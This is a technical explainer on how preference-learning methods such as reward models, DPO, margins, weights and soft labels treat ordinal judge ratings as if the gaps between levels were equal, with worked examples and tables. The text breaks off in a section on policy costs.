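# Treating ordinal judge ratings as cardinal quantities in preference learning

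## What kind of number is a rating, and how is it used in training?

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training that uses judgments of quality. A judge, either a person or another AI model, rates responses to a prompt or says which of two is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones the judge favoured. Many of these judgments are numbers or graded phrases, such as "4 out of 5" or "slightly better". The ratings are ordered, so 4 is better than 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Many training methods still do arithmetic on the numbers as though the steps were equal.

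Suppose a judge scores three responses to the same prompt 2, 3 and 5. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and if the loss uses differences between scores, the step from 3 to 5 counts twice as much as the step from 2 to 3. The judge may not have meant this. Perhaps the response scored 2 contained a false claim, the one scored 3 was correct but clumsy, and the one scored 5 gave the same answer as the 3 in better prose. The judge might well consider correcting the false claim the bigger improvement, in which case the scores would put the responses in the right order but misrepresent the size of the gaps between them.

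### Scale types and the relabelling test

The usual terms for this problem come from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined four types of scale by how the numbers can be changed and still be used in the same way.

| Scale | What it establishes | Changes that leave it intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap | Football players' numbers |
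| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length |

The middle two rows matter most for preference learning. An ordinal scale puts items in order but doesn't fix the distances between them. On an interval scale, which machine-learning papers tend to call cardinal, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured.

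The table implies that a conclusion from ordinal data should hold under any monotone relabelling, meaning any replacement of the numbers that keeps their order. A conclusion from interval data has to hold only under linear rescaling, such as turning 2, 3 and 5 into 20, 30 and 50, where the second gap is still twice the first.

When ratings are only ordinal, ranking models by their average rating can depend on which numbers are assigned to the levels. If one model's two responses score 3 and 3 and another's score 2 and 5, the second model has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Relabeling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 keeps their order, but the first model now averages 4 and the second 3.5, so the ranking flips even though no judge changed a verdict.

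Stevens wrote that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that there was "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for averaging their values because doing so often led to fruitful results. But he warned that means and standard deviations are inaccurate to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

Statisticians have criticised Stevens's scheme more harshly than he criticised people who broke its rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collected the objections and argued that scale type depends on the question someone asks of the data. For example, the number 126 on a raffle ticket is only a label to someone checking for a prize, but if the organisers gave out tickets in sequence from 1, it is also a count of the people who had arrived by then. They cite John Tukey's point that measurements with small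 calibration errors are not strictly interval either, and that reducing them to ranks would discard much of their information. They also quote Louis Guttman's statement that "What is required is a loss function" in his rejection of the idea of permitted statistics.

Guttman's remark fits preference learning well, since training always uses a loss function that someone chose. The objections are good arguments against a rule about what analysts may do, but the relabelling test is still usable as a sensitivity check. An analyst can renumber the ratings in the same order, train again, and see whether the model changes. It will stay the same if the loss uses only which score is higher, but will generally change if the loss uses the size of the gap. In that case, it matters how unequal the intervals between ratings really are.

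### Pointwise ratings and graded comparisons

Ordinal judgments come in two main formats. In a pointwise rating, the judge scores one response by itself. In a graded comparison, the judge sees two responses side by side and records which is better and by how much. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain both.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the pointwise format in *HelpSteer2*. At least three annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other attributes on a five-point scale, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses. The levels are numbered 0 to 4 rather than 1 to 5, which does not change the gaps between them. The researchers then trained a model to predict the scores by minimising squared error, which penalises a miss of two levels four times as much as a miss of one, wherever on the scale it falls. They call the scores ordinal when explaining how they measured agreement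 between annotators, but the statistic they chose, quadratically weighted kappa, penalises a disagreement by the square of the numerical difference, so it also assumes a spacing between levels.

The same prompts and responses also have graded comparisons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated both responses and then chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better", coded 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign when they preferred the first response. They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, but they could declare neither response valid. The researchers took the three annotations closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. A label of 0 can arise only when annotators disagreed about which response was better, as with −1, −1 and 1. The researchers left these samples, 22%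 of the total, out of training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure for 40,476 samples and kept the zeros in the public release, which gives seven levels from −3 to 3.

Averaging annotations makes the label depend on the spacing between the codes before any training starts. For example, annotations of 1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset records the pair as "better", a label none of the three annotators chose. If the designers had coded the levels as 1, 4 and 5, the same annotations would have had a mean of 2.33. The nearest code would have been 1, so the dataset would have recorded the pair as "slightly better".

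The annotators judged the same responses in both formats, and their graded comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% went with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4, while 58.0% of the slight preferences went with a difference of 1. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-level scale is coarse, so a tie often hides a difference that a direct comparison shows.

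The standard way to interpret both formats is to assume that each response has a latent quality, an unobserved continuous value that the rating reflects. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach for reward modelling. With pointwise ratings, thresholds divide the range of possible qualities into intervals, and the judge reports the interval into which a response falls. With graded comparisons, the thresholds divide the range of possible differences between two responses' qualities. The intervals can differ in width, and some statistical models estimate those widths, but the labels 1, 2 and 3 give only the intervals' order.

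### From judgments to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual route from judgments to a better language model goes through a reward model: a network, typically a language model with a small extra layer, that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard training method. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

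$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Writing $y_c$ for the response the judge chose and $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

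This basic formula uses only the direction of the preference, so it treats "slightly better" and "much better" the same. Methods that also use the degree of preference modify this formula.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues describe this as a drawback, since it means that Bradley-Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts. A model fitted to pointwise ratings is meant to score all responses on a common scale.

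The next stage trains the language model, or policy, to produce responses with high reward. Trained on reward alone it would drift into whatever odd text happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty has an exact form:

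$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses to the same prompt, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of $\exp((r_1 - r_2)/\beta)$.

So the size of a reward difference matters as well as its sign. Suppose the 2, 3 and 5 from the opening example served directly as rewards, with $\beta = 1$ and three equally likely initial responses as the only candidates. The optimal policy would produce them with probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%. Relabeling the scores 2, 3 and 4 keeps their order but changes the probabilities to about 9%, 24% and 67%. A procedure that picked the highest-scoring response would choose the same one in both cases.

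Linear rescaling has much less effect. A constant added to all three rewards cancels, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which developers tune anyway. The ratio of one gap to another still matters, and an interval scale fixes this ratio while an ordinal scale leaves it open.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses and drops out:

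$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as the reward, so anything that would change the reward gaps in RLHF instead changes how far DPO pushes two probabilities apart.

### The spacing hidden in binary comparisons

Training only on plain "A beats B" labels does not avoid the difficulty. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels still outputs numbers with distances between them, and the KL-regularised policy uses those distances. The distances come from how often judges disagree. If a share $p$ of judgments favours A over B, the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

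In the opening example, suppose the response rated 3 beats the response rated 2 in 75% of comparisons, and the response rated 5 beats the one rated 3 in 90%. The log-odds are 1.10 and 2.20. Bradley-Terry training would then make the second reward gap exactly twice the first, this time without using the scores.

That "exactly" depends on the logistic function. The older Thurstone model assumes instead that random errors in judgment follow a normal distribution. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats both as special cases of one model, in which every item has a latent quality and noise blurs each comparison; they differ only in the shape of the noise. The same percentages then give different spacings. Here each gap is a multiple of the gap at 75%:

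| Share preferring the better response | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The choice hardly matters for close contests but matters a good deal for lopsided ones. The data are also thinnest for lopsided contests, since telling a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one takes thousands of judgments of the same pair.

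Oddly, the judge's errors are therefore informative. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that with unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise reveal cardinal information about the reward, whereas comparisons by a judge who never errs reveal only ordinal information. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise and would fail for many other kinds of noise.

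Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to estimate how often one would be preferred to the other. A reward model therefore has to pool similar pairs as if they were repetitions of the same comparison. Pooling also has limits. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed set of items, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry values are determined (up to an added constant) only if the comparisons are strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If one group of items never loses to the rest, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups' values grows, and only other limits on training stop that growth.

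Even a perfectly estimated frequency captures how easily judges can tell two responses apart, not how important the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly every judge would prefer the better response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements about the same size.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related problem with responses that are already good. If one response beats a decent reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, a person would see little difference between them. But their rewards differ by 2.3, and at $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the relative probability of the second by 10. The paper proposes transforming the reward so that it keeps the same order but flattens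 out above the reference answer, which changes the spacing and reduces the factor to 1.01.

Disagreement between judgments may not reflect differences in quality at all. A hurried judge may pay close attention to some pairs and fall back on a default for others, such as choosing the longer response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of each comparison as an attention multiplier times the reward gap, plus a default, and proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate attention, reward gap and default. If defaults can vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits the data. If every default is zero and only attention varies, any rewards that order each compared pair the way most judgments do will fit. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or using a larger reward model does not help.

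## How do rating numbers get into the training loss?

How often judges prefer one response to another shows how easily they can tell the two apart, but not how much the difference matters. Many developers therefore also ask judges to rate the strength of each preference with labels such as "slightly better" or "much better". To use these labels in a training loss, developers have to choose a number for each one and decide where it goes in the formula.

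According to Lambert, developers most often keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, and no method of using the strength of the preference has become standard. Developers who do keep the strength use the rating numbers as margins, weights, target probabilities or values for the reward model to predict. Each use depends on a different assumption about the distances between ratings.

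### The case for using strength of preference

The basic argument for using rating numbers in the loss is that some comparisons matter more than others. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) contrasts a response with toxic content, which a judge would reject strongly, with pairs in which one response is only slightly better. The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses the same formula for both. At equal rewards, it pushes the two responses' rewards apart as strongly for a pair that differs by one clumsy synonym as for a pair in which one summary invents a fact.

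Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, also object that the plain loss gives the preferred response in every pair a target probability of 1. No finite difference in reward gives a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. They argue that this encourages overfitting and that a marginal preference should have a target well below 1.

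There is also evidence that the strength labels carry information. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a helpfulness reward model, built for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, that was trained only on which response annotators preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it. The model's agreement with annotators still rose with the labelled strength, from 54.5% for pairs in the weakest category to 59.8% for "slightly better", 66.9% for "better" and 79.1% for "significantly better".

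Discarding the labels also imposes a scale, because a binary loss in effect codes "slightly better", "better" and "much better" all as 1, which contradicts what the judges reported. Since most datasets compare any two responses only once, the label may also be the only direct evidence of how much the difference between them matters. These are strong reasons to give "much better" a larger number than "slightly better", but they don't settle whether it should be 1.5 times or ten times as large. All the methods below require a choice of ratio.

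### Margins inside the logistic function

Annotators for Llama 2 picked the better of two responses and then one of four labels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". (The last label mixes a small difference with doubt about which response is better.) Write the lead of the chosen response as

$$\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin $m$ from this lead, with a larger margin for a stronger label:

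$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tried a large set of margins (3, 2, 1, 0) and a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) to teach the reward model to put the scores further apart when the responses differ more.

If the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher on a pair with a margin of 3, the loss is the same as for a tie on a pair with no margin. Training therefore keeps widening the score gap on a "significantly better" pair long after the model has put the two responses in the right order.

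The margin is in the same units as the reward, which are log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model. The large set adds one unit per label, so it treats the step from "slightly better" to "better" as equal to the step from "better" to "significantly better". The small set is the large set divided by three, so it also treats these steps as equal. The two sets have different effects in this loss because the logistic function fixes the unit. A lead of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 3 means odds of 20 to 1. On an interval scale, the two sets would be equivalent, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. To justify the margins, a developer therefore needs to know both that the steps between labels are equal and how many units of log-odds a step is worth.

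The same loss can take pointwise ratings. In Lambert's example, the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 2, so the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. A pair scored 4 and 1 gets the same margin. The subtraction is valid only if a one-point gap represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

### Weights outside the logarithm

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

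$$-m \log \sigma(\Delta),$$

with $m$ equal to 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". They also trained a model with the same three numbers as margins, so the two losses differ only in where the number goes.

They describe the weight as a form of repeated sampling. A "much better" pair has the same effect as three copies of the pair in the dataset, so it produces three times the update of a "slightly better" pair with the same gap in reward. The gap doesn't have to reach any particular size, and they point out that this removes the assumption that it should be at least as large as the margin.

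The weights instead need meaningful ratios, which in Stevens's scheme means a ratio scale, a stronger requirement than an interval scale. Multiplying every weight by the same factor has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the unit no longer matters much. But adding 1 to every weight turns 3, 2, 1 into 4, 3, 2, and a "much better" pair then counts for twice as much as a "slightly better" one instead of three times. The ratios also determine how conflicting judgments balance, so with weights of 3 and 1, one "much better" verdict for a response outweighs two "slightly better" verdicts against it.

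The model card *INF Outcome Reward Model* describes INF-ORM, a reward model that uses the same loss with different numbers. Its developers started from an existing dataset of about 80,000 chosen and rejected responses with no strength labels, and had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen response was. They first coded the three grades as 3, 2 and 1, then changed them to 10, 3 and 1. The order of the grades stayed the same, but a "much better" pair now counted as much as ten "slightly better" pairs.

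### Labels as target probabilities

A third approach turns the label into a probability $p$ that the chosen response is the better one, known as a soft label:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The first term rewards a larger lead and the second penalises it. They balance when the model's probability, $\sigma(\Delta)$, equals $p$, so every pair has a finite target for the lead. Afsharrad and colleagues credit this use of graded comparisons to Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models, and illustrate it with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four levels.

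The three losses differ considerably in how strongly they train the model to increase the lead. The next table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to $\Delta$ for a pair with the strongest label, both when the two rewards are equal and when the chosen response already leads by 3.

| Loss for the strongest label | Push at a lead of 0 | Push at a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.05 |
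| Margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Target probability of 0.95 | 0.45 | About 0 |

A weight has most of its effect while the model still scores the two responses equally or in the wrong order. A margin has its largest relative effect later. When the preferred response's reward is ahead by 3, the margin makes the gradient about ten times as large as it is under the plain loss. At that lead, the soft label no longer pushes the rewards apart, and at any larger lead it would pull them back together.

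Equal steps in probability correspond to unequal steps in reward. The four probabilities (0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65) are 0.10 apart, but the matching reward differences are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The top step is 1.21 units of log-odds, two and a half times the bottom step of 0.48.

The probability represents agreement between judges, while "much better" describes the size of a difference. One can be high when the other is low, as with the corrected spelling error. Assigning 0.95 to "much better" and 0.65 to the weakest label therefore assumes that larger differences produce more agreement. That is often true, as the Llama 2 accuracies suggest, but it isn't true by definition.

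### Different numbers for much the same words

The table below compares the codings. The wording of the labels varies slightly ("significantly better" in Llama 2, "much better" in the NVIDIA and INF-ORM data). The last row is an illustration, not a record of what any developer used.

| Source | Much or significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Role of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
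| Touvron and colleagues, large | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Margin |
| Touvron and colleagues, small | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Margin |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 | No such label | Weight |
| *INF Outcome Reward Model* | 10 | 3 | 1 | No such label | Weight |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Probability |

The rows are not directly comparable, since a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 affect the loss differently. For a pair rated "negligibly better", a margin of 0 keeps the pair in training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, whereas a weight of 0 would remove it.

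Even rows with the same role use different spacing between labels. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the step from "better" to "much better" equals the step from "slightly better" to "better". With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the first step is three and a half times the second. Both codings preserve the order of the labels, so the labels alone give no reason to choose one over the other.

Afsharrad and colleagues criticize all these methods because developers pick the numbers by hand and have to tune them again whenever the labels change in number or definition. They also object that the numbers do not come from any model of how a judge chooses a label. Their alternative, ordinal regression, estimates thresholds between the labels from the data.

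### Offsets computed from score differences

Margins, weights and soft labels all carry over to DPO. The lead $\Delta$ is then the difference between two log-probability ratios, each multiplied by $\beta$, instead of a difference between two outputs of a reward model. Amini and colleagues developed the margin version, which they call DPO with an offset (ODPO):

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \delta\right).$$

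The offset $\delta$ can come from a table of labels, as in Llama 2, but they mostly compute it from the scores of the two responses:

$$\delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_c) - \text{score}(y_r)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the offset applies. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO.

The offset $\delta$ has a probabilistic meaning if the reward of each response carries random noise from the Gumbel distribution, since the difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution. Then $\sigma(\Delta - \delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference before noise, is the probability that the chosen response leads by more than $\delta$, and training maximises that probability. This partly answers the complaint that margins have no model behind them, but it doesn't model how judges choose labels. A response that leads by more than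 3 also leads by more than 1, so the events for different labels overlap and their probabilities don't add up to one.

The choice of $f$ is a choice of spacing. In their main experiments Amini and colleagues used the logarithm with $\alpha = 1$. They also tested the plain difference, and a variant that takes the logarithm of each score before subtracting. The offsets for some pairs on a seven-point scale are:

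| Rejected and chosen scores | Gap | Plain difference | Logarithm of the gap | Difference of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.95 |

Every column uses the same ratings but converts them to offsets differently. Under the plain difference, a gap of 6 produces six times the offset of a gap of 1. With the logarithm of the gap, a gap of 1 produces no offset, and widening the gap from 1 to 2 adds as much as widening it from 3 to 6. In the last column, the offset depends on where the pair sits on the scale, and a step at the bottom produces more than four times the offset of a step at the top.

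These differences become very large in the policy. For summarisation, Amini and colleagues used ratings on a seven-point scale and set $\beta$ to 0.5. To reach an offset of 1.79, training has to make the ratio of the chosen summary's probability to the rejected one's 36 times what it is under the reference model. Using the plain difference in ratings would make the offset 6 and the factor about 163,000.

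The logarithm is also negative when the gap is smaller than 1. Two different whole-number ratings are never that close, but classifier scores can be. In an experiment on film reviews, Amini and colleagues used a sentiment classifier's confidence to score negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore always get a negative offset, of −0.69 or lower, while a positive and a negative review get an offset between 0 and 0.69. With a negative offset, the chosen response can have a lower implicit reward than the rejected one without the loss exceeding what ordinary DPO gives for a tie.

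That may be sensible for near-ties, but the point at which offsets turn negative depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would have raised each offset by 2.30 and made many of the negative ones positive. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the right scaling of the offset may depend on the task.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin for each pair from the model being trained instead of from the judge. The larger the lead the model already gives the chosen response, the larger the margin, with a penalty that keeps the margins from drifting too far from uniform. This avoids assigning numbers to the judge's labels, but the margins then reflect the model's current confidence, and a judge's view that a close call was important cannot affect the loss.

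### Score differences as target probabilities

Kim and colleagues apply the soft-label idea to score differences. Their method, margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), sets the target probability for a pair whose scores differ by $m$ to

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m),$$

and then uses the soft-label loss above, either for a reward model or for DPO. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the lead equals $\gamma m$. MMPO therefore assumes that quality rises by the same amount, $\gamma$ units of log-odds, with every point on the judge's scale. Of the methods that start from score differences, it makes the equal-spacing assumption most directly.

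Kim and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ for validation accuracy. Its values don't behave like a property of the judge, although their name for it, "rationality coefficient", suggests that it describes how reliably the judge picks the better response. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10, they used $\gamma = 2.2$ for DPO with a 2-billion-parameter model, 1.1 for DPO with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.5 for reward models. A one-point difference thus stood for a 90%, 75% or 62% chance that the higher-scored response was better, although the judge and the ratings were the same.

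They also trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), where a response's score comes from its Reddit votes. For the larger models they set $\gamma$ to 0.3, so a one-vote lead gives a target of 57% and a ten-vote lead gives 95%. About a quarter of the pairs in the full dataset differ by between 27 and 43,000 votes. Their targets all exceed 99.9%, which makes them nearly the same as ordinary binary labels. The logistic function compresses large differences, so the assumption of equal steps matters most for pairs whose scores are close.

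The smaller $\gamma$ for votes makes sense because one vote is weaker evidence of quality than one point from a judge. Kim and colleagues offer much the same explanation. But a single multiplier stretches or shrinks the whole scale uniformly, so if the step in quality from 4 to 5 is twice the step from 7 to 8, no value of $\gamma$ can represent both.

### Regression on pointwise scores

Regression is the most direct route from a rating to a reward. The reward model predicts the score $s$ that the judge gave, and the loss is the squared error:

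$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2.$$

The rating scale becomes the reward scale. HelpSteer2 rates helpfulness from 0 to 4, so the model learns to score a "perfectly helpful" response (4) one unit above a "mostly helpful" one (3), and a response rated 1 the same distance above one rated 0. Later training treats the two improvements as equally valuable.

Regression assumes less than the methods above in one respect, because it needs only an interval scale, not a natural zero or a conversion into log-odds. Changing the scores from 0–4 to 0–100 in equal steps only stretches the reward, and developers can compensate by adjusting $\beta$. Regression also gives scores that people can interpret. Wang and colleagues report that predictions from their regression models typically stay between 0 and 4, whereas their best model trained on comparisons gave benchmark responses rewards from −33.50 to 2.65. A developer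 can choose to keep only responses that a regression model scores above 3, for example, but can't set a meaningful cut-off on the comparison model's rewards.

Models that predict several attributes also need weights to combine their predictions into one reward. HelpSteer2, for example, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of the five predictions assumes that a point on one scale is always worth the same number of points on another. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on helpfulness alone, which avoids this assumption.

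Some developers combine regression with comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict helpfulness scores and then continued training it with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss. The first stage treats adjacent scores as equally far apart, and the second gives comparisons weights of 3, 2 and 1. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained with a preference loss and a regularisation term, which uses grades of single responses to constrain what the model learns.

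*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead presents a reward model that outputs a probability for every level of a rating scale. Its basic loss raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. That probability depends only on the order of the levels, so the loss passes the relabelling test. The spacing between levels still matters in two other places. An optional training stage uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to steer each response towards one region of the scale, so someone has to decide where the regions begin and end. The model also outputs a single continuous score, and deriving it from the probabilities requires giving each level a number.

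### Selecting pairs by score gap

Rating numbers can affect training even when they don't appear in the loss. If a developer drops pairs with small score differences and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO, the dropped pairs have a weight of 0 and the others have a weight of 1. The published loss shows only that training used which response was preferred in each pair, and the use of score differences appears only in the description of the data.

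Kim and colleagues compared this kind of filter with their own method. Keeping only UltraFeedback pairs with a score difference above 1 left 58% of the data, and a cut-off of 2 left 35%. Such a filter depends on the spacing of the scale as much as a margin does. A cut-off of 1 drops a pair scored 7 and 8 and keeps a pair scored 7 and 9, but renumbering the levels without changing their order could reverse either decision.

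Wang and colleagues also applied a filter of this kind to the HelpSteer2-Preference data, removing the 10% of tasks in which the three closest annotations spanned more than two points. For example, annotations of 1, 1 and 3 span two points and pass, while −1, 1 and 2 span three and fail. Because the scale has no 0, two people who slightly prefer opposite responses are two points apart, as far as two people who agree on the better response but call it "slightly better" and "much better". The coding therefore affects which tasks pass the filter, including for the plain Bradley-Terry model in the same study, which was also trained on the filtered data.

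Choosing pairs by rank is safer, because any renumbering that keeps the order produces the same pairs. Sun and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one. This procedure still favours large differences, since it leaves out every comparison involving the middle three responses, but it assumes nothing about how far apart the scores are.

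## What does a wrong spacing do to the learned reward and policy?

A margin, weight or target probability makes the loss depend on the distances between ratings, which choosing pairs by rank does not. In a simple case, algebra gives the exact effect of these distances on the learned reward.

Suppose a share $p$ of judges prefers the first of two responses and the rest prefer the second. All of them use the same label, so every judgment carries the same margin $m$. Writing $d$ for the first response's lead in reward, the average loss is

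$$-p\log\sigma(d-m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-m).$$

In practice $p$ describes a group of similar pairs that the reward model treats alike.

### What a margin does to one pair

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

$$p\,\sigma(m-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(m+d).$$

The left side is the total push from judgments for the first response, and the right side is the push from judgments for the second. This is a quadratic equation in $e^d$, with the solution

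$$e^{d}=\frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2m}}}{2(1-p)e^{-m}}.$$

With no margin, it reduces to $p/(1-p)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry odds. The table lists the lead $d$ for margins of 1 and 3, the values that Llama 2's developers tried for "significantly better".

| Share preferring the first response | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
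| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

Within each row, the judges and their choices are the same. In the 75% row, KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 3 without a margin, by 6 with a margin of 1, and by 40 with a margin of 3. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are 9, 35 and about 1,600. The same calculation applies to the offset that Amini and colleagues add to DPO, where $d$ is the lead in implicit reward.

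The lead grows because the margin affects the two groups of judgments differently. At a lead of 1.10 and a margin of 3, each judgment for the first response pushes the lead up with strength 0.87, and each judgment for the second pushes it down with strength 0.98. The second group's push per judgment is already near the maximum the logistic loss allows, so the first group, which is larger, outweighs it until the lead reaches 3.70.

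A margin also changes the relative sizes of the leads, not just the unit of reward. A margin of 3 reduces the ratio between the lead at 90% agreement and the lead at 75% from 2 to 1.4. The proportional increase is largest for pairs that nearly split the judges. As $p$ approaches 50%, the margin multiplies the lead by $(1+e^m)/2$, which is 10.5 for a margin of 3. At 51%, the lead rises from 0.04 to 0.41.

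Larger gaps in reward are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has become better at telling responses apart. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade the strength of preference in part of a public Anthropic dataset and used the grades as margins. They took the wider spread of reward differences as a sign of better discrimination. But a margin widens the spread even when it adds no information about which response judges prefer. The share of pairs the model orders correctly is a better test because it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

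### What the extra distance costs the policy

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward.

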